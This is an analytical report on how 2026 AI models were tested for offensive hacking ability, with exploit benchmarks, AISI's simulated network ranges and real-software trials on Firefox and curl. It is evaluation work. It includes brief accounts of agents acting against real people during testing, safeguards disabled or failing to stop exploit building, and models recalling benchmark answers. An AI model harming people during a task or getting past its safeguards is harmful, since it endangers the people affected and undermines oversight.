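Cutting off internet access does not help if a model saw the answers during training. OpenAI tested for this on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks that it had published in 2024. It had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini reproduced one task's description and exact fix from the task's identification number alone.

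Some of the tasks were also faulty, though three engineers had checked each one before publication. OpenAI took 138 tasks that an older model, o3, did not consistently solve over 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", but the instructions never mentioned that name. In another, the instructions described one bug, but the tests checked for three. The 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked tasks that o3 had often failed, but the faulty tasks still make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500.

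Faults like these make scores too low, while leaks make them too high, and a task can have both problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the instructions did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's later release notes.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that OpenAI later audited that benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. No model could have scored above about 70% if all the broken tasks were impossible, but some had tests that were too lenient, and models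 may have passed others by guessing or remembering what the tests required.

Even a sound benchmark can't be used to rank the best models once it is saturated, meaning that they all score close to the maximum. The real maximum may be well below 100% because some tasks are flawed. In CyberGym, agents try to crash programs using descriptions of 1,507 old flaws. Epoch AI found about 5% of the descriptions too vague to follow, and suspects that the benchmark is essentially saturated. A top score is still good evidence that a model can crash programs in this way, but it can't show which of two top models is the better attacker.

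### ExploitBench and ExploitGym

Two benchmarks from May 2026 are much harder. In both, an agent must turn known flaws in real software into exploits that run code the attacker chooses. The benchmarks differ in whether the software's usual protections are switched on, which greatly affects how dangerous the models look.

In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) tested agents on the 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine mentioned earlier, with the protections left on. Both work at Carnegie Mellon University, and Brumley also works at the security company Bugcrowd. Each agent got the published repair, which shows where the flaw was, and three attempts of up to 300 steps. The grader credits 16 stages on the way to a complete exploit. To prove that it can read memory, for instance, an exploit must return a random number that the grader has just hidden at a new address, and do so in all three rounds.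 These checks defeated 429 submissions that had a fixed address written into them.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached the last stage, running its own code, with 18 of the 41 flaws. It typically succeeded in two of its three attempts. In one case it used a method that Lee and another exploit writer had considered and rejected as too complicated to work reliably. None of the eight publicly available models reached the last stage in the main runs, and GPT-5.5 did so once with OpenAI's own scaffold. (The Decoder's higher figures, 21 flaws for Mythos Preview and two for GPT-5.5, match the numbers with which the models got past V8's sandbox in these runs, one stage short of running code. The hints it mentioned were automatic reminders from the test software.)

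Benchmark scores depend heavily on how success is defined. Claude Opus 4.7 could trigger 24 of the flaws and Mythos Preview 37, so a benchmark that measured only triggering would have made Opus 4.7 look about two-thirds as capable, even though it never ran its own code.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) contains 898 flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the core of Linux. University researchers designed the benchmark and wrote the paper with staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For each flaw, an agent got an input that triggers it, one attempt and two hours. In the main test, the researchers switched off protections such as address randomisation, which moves code and data around in memory so that an attacker can't predict where they are. They then switched the protections on and reran the tasks each model had solved.

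| Model | ExploitGym, protections off | ExploitGym, solved tasks repeated with protections on | ExploitGym, V8 only: off, then on | ExploitBench, protections on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 of 898 | 45 | 38, then 17 | 18 of 41 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 of 898 | 21 | 27, then 3 | 0 of 41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 of 898 | 0 | 2, then 0 | 0 of 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 of 898 | 0 | 3, then 0 | 0 of 41 |

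GPT-5.5 solved about three-quarters as many tasks as Mythos Preview with protections off, but fewer than half as many with them on, when it solved almost none of the V8 tasks. Retesting the models on the same tasks with protections on gives better evidence of the protections' effect than comparing the two benchmarks, which also differ in the number of attempts, the help given and the choice of flaws. The flaws Lee and Brumley chose were all known or strongly suspected to allow a complete exploit, whereas ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of theirs probably do, even without protections. The retest probably undercounts slightly what the models can solve with protections on, because each model got only one new attempt, and only at tasks it had solved the first time.

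The ranking also depends on the target. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on Linux, succeeding 22 times to 12 with protections off and 8 times to 3 with them on.

ExploitGym counts a success only if an AI judge finds that the agent used the flaw it was given. Agents often found and used a more useful flaw nearby. Counting every captured flag would raise Mythos Preview's score to 226 and GPT-5.5's to 210. These larger counts are arguably more relevant for estimating damage, since the victim is harmed whichever flaw the attacker uses. But ExploitGym uses old versions of software, so some of the extra flaws may have been described in the models' training data and fixed in current versions.

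Several details of the testing could favour one model over another. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview itself and gave it an extra file of instructions, and only a Claude model judged its successes. On 58 runs that people had also judged, Claude wrongly approved two and OpenAI's judge made no mistakes, so any bias from the judging is probably small. The two-hour limit held Mythos Preview back, since it kept solving more tasks when given six hours, while Opus 4.6 solved about 15 in the first half-hour and then no more. Scores can also understate ability. Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6, partly because it often decided early that a flaw could not be exploited and gave up.

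The companies allowed the researchers to test the models without safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters and account checks that limit what a released model will do. When the researchers turned OpenAI's normal filters back on and used the standard prompt, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits. They did not test how well the filters would work against someone who tried to disguise the request.

ExploitBench comes closer to real conditions, but Lee and Brumley warn against treating its scores as a rate of successful attacks. Their agents had a single known version of V8 to attack and a description of the flaw. A criminal would not know exactly which version each user had, would need to make the exploit do something profitable, and would also face the obstacles described earlier for Firefox.

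### Epoch AI's index

In June 2026 Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into a single index, the Cyber-ECI. The index estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI also lowered the maximum score for benchmarks that it knew contained impossible tasks. It set the maximum for ExploitGym at 65%, and found that any maximum from 50% upwards gave much the same result.

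Epoch AI then fitted a straight line to the scores of models since early 2025 and measured how far ahead of the line each new model was. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain, but Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview much better at building exploits.

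This gap did not show in the comparisons mentioned earlier, where the two models looked about equal. The early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Also, even a much better model can gain only a few points on nearly saturated tests.

The index is only as reliable as its scores, many of which Epoch AI took from the companies' own reports. It read others off published charts. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from four tests: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's simulated networks and a smart-contract test that Anthropic wrote. Epoch AI took the model's perfect score on the smart-contract test from a comment under a post. But the lead doesn't depend only on Anthropic's claims, because university researchers built and graded ExploitBench, and AISI, a government body, ran the simulated networks.

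Most of the fifteen benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated public benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so the index can't show whether Mythos Preview was also a large advance in finding them. The index measures progress in months and has no link to losses.

Anthropic released a successor, Claude Mythos 5, in June. On CyScenarioBench, the security company Irregular's test of complete attacks, Anthropic reported scores of 36.7% for Mythos 5, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Epoch AI judged Mythos 5 only modestly better than Mythos Preview at security tasks.

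The trend also gives a rough idea of how much time Anthropic could gain for defenders by withholding Mythos Preview. If progress continued along Epoch AI's trend line, a typical leading model would match the April version in about November 2026, with a confidence interval from July 2026 to May 2027.

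## Government tests on simulated networks

Most of the benchmarks above test an agent on one flaw at a time. AISI, a UK government institute that neither makes nor sells models, has tried to measure whether an agent can carry out a whole attack on a company's network.

AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. It began by questioning chatbots, then set them capture-the-flag tasks, and later built cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising or testing attacks. An AISI researcher said in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute often has little time with a model before its release, so it relies on automated tests.

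### Capture-the-flag results

Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. That figure is an average over five runs, each with up to 50 million tokens.

AISI also uses short hacking tasks to measure the pace of progress. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and estimated how long the rest would take them. It then calculated the length of task, in expert time, that each model could complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that was 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of task models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated the doubling time at eight months.

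Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, but the test has too few hard tasks to measure by how much. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep the results comparable with older ones.

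### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over completely, and ends with stealing data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the scaffold as standard. The model reasons, issues a command, reads the result and repeats. The agent has ordinary security tools, and the scaffold condenses the agent's history when it gets too long. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt and counts how many steps the agent completes.

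In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The three successful attempts reached step 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Both models' averages depend on how many tokens they were allowed to use. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached 100 million tokens, so an attacker who used more would probably do better.

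Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an organisation that runs industrial equipment. The failure was weak evidence that it could not attack industrial systems, because it got stuck in the range's ordinary office computers.

A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. According to Epoch AI, this was the version Anthropic gave its partners in April, and every other model scored zero of ten on Cooling Tower. AISI's first report therefore understated the capabilities of the model the partners had received.

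### How little ten attempts settle

Three successes in ten attempts do not mean that the model's success rate is 30%. If its true rate were about 7%, it would succeed three or more times in ten only 2.5% of the time. If its true rate were about 65%, it would succeed three or fewer times only 2.5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from roughly 7% to 65%. The same calculation for AISI's other results gives:

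| Range | Model | Complete attacks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Cooling Tower | Any other model tested | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |

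The improvement from three successes to six could easily be luck. There is more than a one-in-three chance that two equally good models with nine successes between them in 20 attempts would differ by at least three successes. Other tests also found the newer version stronger, though, so the improvement is probably real. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval would narrow to between 21% and 40%.

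An attacker with a 7% success rate needs about ten attempts to have an even chance of taking over the network. With a 65% success rate, two attempts give an 88% chance. A company that notices failed break-ins has far more opportunity to stop the first attacker than the second.

The intervals cover only the chance variation between repeated attempts on one range, so AISI could not learn how the model performs on other networks by running more attempts on that range. A company with differently arranged machines and different security mistakes could be much easier or harder to attack.

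### What AISI's first ranges leave out

AISI says that its ranges are easier than many real networks. They have no active defenders or defensive software, and an agent is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The agent also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. The Last Ones was designed to have a route to the end, which a real company's network may not have.

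AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. AISI said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

This supports part of what Anthropic claimed in April, since AISI saw the model carry out a long attack without human steering. But the designers of The Last Ones planted its flaws, so the range can't be used to test the claim that the model found thousands of unknown flaws. AISI also didn't test whether the model surpasses all but the most skilled humans, since it only estimated that an expert would take 20 hours and didn't have experts compete with the model.

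### Models that anyone can download

AISI tested Mythos Preview when only Anthropic's chosen partners could use it. By July, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, were testing Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which planned to let anyone download it. The results are in CAISI (2026).

Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two finished six and seven times in ten. GLM-5.2, previously the best downloadable model at hacking, reached step 11. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never ran its own code with any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models did so with about 20.

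One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to 45%. Even so, about three months after AISI's report on Mythos Preview, a downloadable model completed an attack that no model was known to have completed before.

The two institutes tested the US models with safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers would not get the same results. Kimi K3's safeguards were on, but they did not stop it from developing exploits or attacking the range. Its lower score may therefore be closer to what a criminal could get from it.

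Downloadable models are not far behind closed ones on short tasks. The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on AISI's 70 short hacking tasks. In 2025, AISI had measured delays of six to ten months. But on The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and Opus 4.6 reached step 16. A model can apparently catch up on single tasks before it can combine them into a long attack, so the delay for complete attacks may be longer than four months.

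### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a firm doing sensitive commercial research. AISI and the US security company SpecterOps spent five months building it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the network's security design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), nobody planted a route for the agent to find.

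The network has separate areas for office work, administration and research, each with its own accounts. Its defences include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted traffic between machines, and endpoint protection software, which monitors each computer for suspicious activity (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The agent started with a connection to the network but no account on it. Its task was to gain administrator control over the Windows machines in the research area.

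OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the other, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Twelve successes in 12 attempts is much more conclusive than three in ten, with a 95% interval of 74% to 100% for the success rate on this range. Because no attempts failed, the published costs are also more useful than the cost of one lucky run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model use, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) takes its title from the fastest attempt, which cost about $50.

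AISI says that, besides running existing tools, the agents formed hypotheses about how the network's services behaved, tested those hypotheses, and wrote or repaired their own software. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier simulated networks.

The defences still had large gaps. Zorz reports that no security team was on duty, and no person or AI responded to alarms. AISI had switched off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored login secrets, because they did not work well on simulated machines. When AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the software lacked the security updates released from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no real users, none of the old equipment that accumulates in a real company, and none of the cloud services most organisations now rely on. Some of these differences from real networks probably made the range easier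 to attack, but the lack of careless users and forgotten machines probably made it harder.

AISI also misconfigured the network's router, which let the agents disguise their traffic as internal and reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. According to EconoTimes, this error did not give them any login credentials. They still had to defeat the inner defences, but the test does not show how often they would have got through the outer ones.

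According to Constantin, AISI said its results also support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet its "Critical" threshold. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can either build working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy provides evidence for the second condition but little for the first. The rating is hard to dismiss as mere advertising, because a government institute has seen the models do something so close to what it describes.

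SpecterOps has a commercial connection with OpenAI. SpecterOps (2026) announced that it had joined OpenAI's partner network on 5 November, five days before AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI ran the tests itself, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that the range was not built for every OpenAI model to pass. AISI says it expects to test other companies' models on the range.

The NCSC treated the result as a reason to act, telling organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI changes the risks they all face.

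### What difference the defences made

Zero Energy's defences did not stop the two strongest models. Nobody can calculate how much the defences lowered the success rate by comparing Zero Energy with The Last Ones, because the two networks differ in other ways too.

The harder range, Zero Energy, separated models that had scored similarly on easier tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the company's short network-attack tasks. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

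GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same on evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, in Irregular's tests, at 52% and 51%. AISI's range did not test this skill against people who could respond. An agent that needs 15 hours to take over a network gives a security team most of a day to notice it, and better exploits may not help it stay hidden. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. This is consistent with AISI's result, because AISI's network had nobody watching it and some protections switched off.

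The security company Alias Robotics, working with researchers at the University of Naples Federico II and the simulation company CYBER RANGES, has tested AI agents against a defender that responds. In their experiments, a second AI agent monitored the network and closed off routes during the attack. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that the attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%. This wide range suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the network and defender. Alias Robotics promotes AI defence as a business, so its result needs the same independent checking as an AI company's claim about attacks.

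The US contractor Booz Allen tested a situation that AISI's ranges left out, in which agents started outside a network and had no password. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Claude Mythos broke in and took control, while the seven other models failed. Given a stolen employee password, three of those seven also took full control. For most of these models, the starting access that AISI provides could therefore determine whether an attack succeeds. A cheap change to the scaffold also erased Booz Allen's ranking of the models.

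In a two-week exercise, AISI staff also used several models to search for faults in a defended cloud system, a test copy of the institute's own research platform. They found and fixed several, including a wrong setting that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. People directed the search, so it is not evidence that an agent could have done the same alone. But nobody had planted the faults, and AISI's security staff had previously missed at least one of them.

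Realism also creates problems for the tester. AISI paused its riskiest tests after agents with internet access acted against real people in July 2026. It resumed most testing around the start of October, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Zero Energy had no internet connection, which protected outsiders but meant the agents could not look up information or download tools during the attack, as a criminal's agent could.

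## Trials on real software and paid work

Test designers choose the flaws in a practice network and what counts as a solution in a benchmark. They don't make those choices when an agent searches a working web browser for flaws or does a job that a customer once paid for. Programmers introduced the browser's flaws by accident, and its maintainers decide whether each reported flaw is real. If a flaw was previously unknown, the agent can't have learned about it in training.

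Live networks also differ from exercises in their size and rules. According to *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026), capture-the-flag tasks usually involve one application or a small piece of a network, while a company's network has many kinds of service in separate segments that an attacker must cross. *Penetration testing* means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Owners restrict methods that could interrupt their business, such as guessing huge numbers of passwords. Criminals ignore such rules, so a trial on a live network may understate what the same agent could do in an attack. Simple tests can also mislead buyers. According to *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), an agent that does well on single-goal exercises may fail on a realistic target without anyone noticing, and a capable agent may score poorly on exercises that have little to do with real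 attacks.

Realistic trials are less controlled than benchmarks. A benchmark's tester can give every model the same tasks and budget. A company that tries a new model on its own software usually also spends more, assigns skilled engineers and improves the scaffold. If it then finds more flaws than last year, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the model unless there is a comparison group, such as an equally skilled team with the same money and an older model. Most of the trials from 2026 had no comparison group.

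### Serious flaws at 21 organisations

Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity CVEs at 21 notable organisations that used Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The count was about 2.4 times its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 3.6 times in May. Epoch AI expected it to keep growing because flaws are often added to the public catalogue some time after they are discovered.

The timing fits Anthropic's claim that the model is exceptionally good at finding flaws, but it also fits a surge in spending. The partners had free credits from Anthropic, and OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, added to the investment. If an older model found one serious flaw for every $1,000 spent, and a company raised its monthly budget from $10,000 to $36,000, its count would rise by 260% with no improvement in the model. In practice, the later flaws would cost more to find, because the easy ones go first. To separate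 the two explanations, Epoch AI would need to know how many flaws each model finds for the same money.

Reports from the partners have the same weakness. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that the leading models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. It credited OpenAI's models as well as Mythos Preview, so its report is better evidence that AI helps than that Mythos Preview stands out. Amazon's cloud division did say that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both noted that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide which of these flaws to fix. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws is probably mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better.

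### Firefox

Mozilla's published information about its search of Firefox shows that many things changed at once. In early 2026 Anthropic searched the browser with Claude Opus 4.6 and sent Mozilla 112 reports in two weeks. Mozilla issued 22 CVEs for them, 14 of high severity, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Firefox 150 then fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla had found using an early version of Mythos Preview. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, called the number extraordinary.

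Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. The second search found far more flaws than the first, but the share rated high severity was about the same, 66% compared with 64%.

Between the two searches, Mozilla built its own scaffold on top of its fuzzing system, which feeds a program many odd inputs to try to make it crash. The scaffold let a model write and run a test for each possible flaw, so Mozilla could discard those that it couldn't reproduce. Engineers watched the first runs and adjusted the prompts, then ran many copies at once, each searching a different file. Before they had Mythos Preview, they used Opus 4.6 to find what Mozilla calls an impressive number of previously unknown flaws. Mozilla credits its progress to both better models and better ways of using them.

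The monthly totals also rose in stages. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws in a typical month of 2025, 60 to 70 in February and again in March 2026, and 423 in April. Its breakdown of the April total gives roughly these figures:

| How Mozilla learned of the flaw | Flaws fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
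| Other AI models with the same scaffold | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outsiders | 41 |

Mythos Preview found almost three-quarters of the flaws, and other models with the same scaffold found about 9%. This is the closest thing to a comparison group in Mozilla's account, but the comparison would be fair only if Mozilla had run the other models as much, and on code that Mythos Preview had not already searched.

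CVE counts are also an unreliable measure of how many flaws a search found. Mozilla groups the flaws its own staff find, so three CVEs in Firefox 150 cover 316 flaws. Some other browser makers issue no CVEs for flaws they find themselves. A change in how an organisation groups or issues CVEs would look like a change in its security.

Mozilla assigns its high rating from the way the program crashes and generally does not build an exploit to check, so a high rating does not show that a flaw can be used in a working attack. When the model looked for ways out of the browser's sandbox, Mozilla let it alter the code running inside, which gave it a head start. The logs also show many attempts at one kind of escape that outside researchers had used in earlier years. All of them failed because Mozilla had since changed the browser's design to block the whole category.

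More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, which removed several hundred flaws from the browser. The trial therefore probably reduced the damage an attacker could do to users who install the updates.

### curl

The best-known negative result comes from curl, a small program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer to try Mythos Preview but never received access. Someone who had access used the model to scan curl's code and sent him a report on 6 May 2026.

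The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in about 178,000 lines of curl's code. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that his security team spent some hours on the list and agreed with one, which they rated low severity. Three others were behaviours that curl's documentation already describes, and the last was a bug but not a vulnerability. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and almost none were false alarms.

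Over the previous eight to ten months, tools from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl, and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more advanced kinds of flaw than those tools had, and concluded that "the big hype around this model so far was primarily marketing". He added that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find, that curl was only one project, and that AI tools in general are far better at finding flaws than traditional ones. Curl was also a hard test for the model, since he counts it among the most carefully checked programs.

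Later posts by Stenberg, including *curl on OSS-Scanner*, make Epoch AI's interpretation of the result unlikely, namely that earlier AI tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found. AISLE had been credited with five published curl vulnerabilities by April and 35 by the autumn, after its engineers had worked on the code for about a year. In November, Stenberg put curl's total for 2026 at 81, compared with 188 for its entire history as of May. Programmers may have introduced some of these flaws after the May scan, but the scan evidently missed many others. A single scan is therefore weak evidence of the model's limits, and AISLE's record suggests that persistence and skilled people matter a great deal.

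On 15 September Luna Tong, an Anthropic employee, used the company's new OSS Scanner to find a more serious flaw, which Stenberg described as one of the worst in curl in a long time. A malicious server could use it to run its own code on a computer that was uploading a file. The flaw came from a mistake in how curl handles memory, and the May report had listed no flaws of that kind. The project brought its next release forward to 14 October, and Stenberg (2026) announced that the release would also fix 21 lesser vulnerabilities.

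Even this flaw would be hard to exploit. The victim would have to upload a file of roughly the right size to the attacker's server, and the attack would depend on how curl's memory was arranged, which varies between systems. The attacker would have only about 23 bytes for the code. Stenberg thought most attempts would just crash the program.

In November the OSS Scanner sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. The maintainers' verdicts on them show what can happen to a raw count:

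| The maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong: the suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 described real defects, but a headline claiming 45 vulnerabilities would have given a number nine times too high. Some of the difference arose because curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability. Anthropic's tool had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, so it did not exaggerate how serious the flaws were.

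Stenberg writes that AI now plays some part in every vulnerability report curl receives. He says invented flaws have almost disappeared, but accurate reports arrive faster than the maintainers can comfortably handle. Since 26 October, the project has dealt with low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that more people can help, which he concedes gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them.

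### Cheap models on the same flaws

AISLE's small, cheap models recognised the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had showcased, but AISLE had shown them where to look. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?* raises this objection. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort confirms that AISLE isolated the faulty function for the models and told them that part of its input came from the network. He says the test does not show that small models could find and exploit the flaw unaided.

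A test that tells models where to look also doesn't show whether they can distinguish flawed code from safe code. After a reader raised this, Fort gave six of the models both the faulty function and the repaired one, three times each. They reported a vulnerability in all 18 runs on the faulty code but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code, and only one model was right every time.

False alarms like these would ruin a search of a whole program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, and a model flags all ten but also 5% of the safe ones. It would report about 500 false alarms along with the ten real flaws, so a reviewer would have good reason to distrust any single report. The 5% rate is generous to the model, though repaired code is probably harder to judge than ordinary safe code.

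The models differed more on a subtler flaw, which had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. Only one of the eight fully explained it, and another said the code was sound. None came up with the method Mythos Preview had used to deliver its FreeBSD exploit in 15 pieces. Several proposed other methods, but AISLE did not test them.

AISLE then tried to answer the objection in *System Over Model*, which describes a simple scaffold that scans an entire codebase without being told where to look. With it, models as small as the cheapest one in the first test repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw. AISLE also reports new FreeBSD bugs that the maintainers have confirmed. These are better evidence than the rediscovery, because AISLE could not have designed its scaffold around flaws that nobody knew about. In a separate post, AISLE says it found three further FreeBSD vulnerabilities after Anthropic had finished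 searching the system. This does not show that AISLE is ahead of Anthropic, because AISLE searched second and any two searches are likely to find different flaws.

AISLE sells a system that can run on many companies' models, so it gains if customers believe the system matters more than the model. But Stenberg's team confirmed the flaws AISLE found in curl, which supports at least part of the claim. Together with the exploit tests in earlier sections, this evidence suggests that withholding Mythos Preview did more to keep criminals from building exploits than to keep them from finding flaws.

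### Agents and professionals on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with a comparison group. Researchers from Stanford University, Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Gray Swan AI paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for weaknesses in a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. They gave the same task to six existing combinations of scaffold and model, and to two versions of ARTEMIS, a scaffold they had built. The professionals and the AI agents all started with the access of an ordinary student.

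In ARTEMIS, one model assigns work to other copies, up to eight at once in this trial. A separate part tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. The researchers counted only the first ten hours of each run, to match the time they had asked the professionals to spend. They scored each weakness on how serious it was and how much skill it took to find and exploit.

| Participant | Findings submitted | Share valid | Score | Place out of 15 |
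|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 | 1 |
| ARTEMIS, several companies' models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 | 2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 | 3 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 53.2 | 7 |
| OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 | 11 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 | 13 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 | 14 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 | 15 |

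The other three agents found nothing. Two refused the task, and the third got stuck while surveying the network.

The researchers designed both ARTEMIS and the scoring, but the better version's high rank does not depend on how they weighted the scores. It also comes second on seriousness alone, and third on either difficulty or the number of valid findings. But each agent ran once and there were only ten professionals, too few for a statistical test, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. The professional who won had also studied the network before the timed test began.

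ARTEMIS made mistakes that a person would easily avoid. It reported that it had logged in with default passwords because the server returned "200 OK", when the server had only sent it back to the login page. It also struggled with graphical screens. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a web page for remote access, while ARTEMIS reported minor faults in the same page and moved on. But working from the command line let it break into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers refused to open its outdated page.

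The researchers also gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses it had missed, and with enough help it found all four. Its main difficulty was therefore finding where to look, which supports the objection to AISLE's first test.

ARTEMIS's most quotable cost, $18 an hour compared with about $60 for an average American penetration tester, is for the version that came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the tester. Neither figure includes the cost of the person who watched each agent throughout and could stop it. However, the professionals in this trial received up to $200 an hour, so even the $59 version was cheap by comparison.

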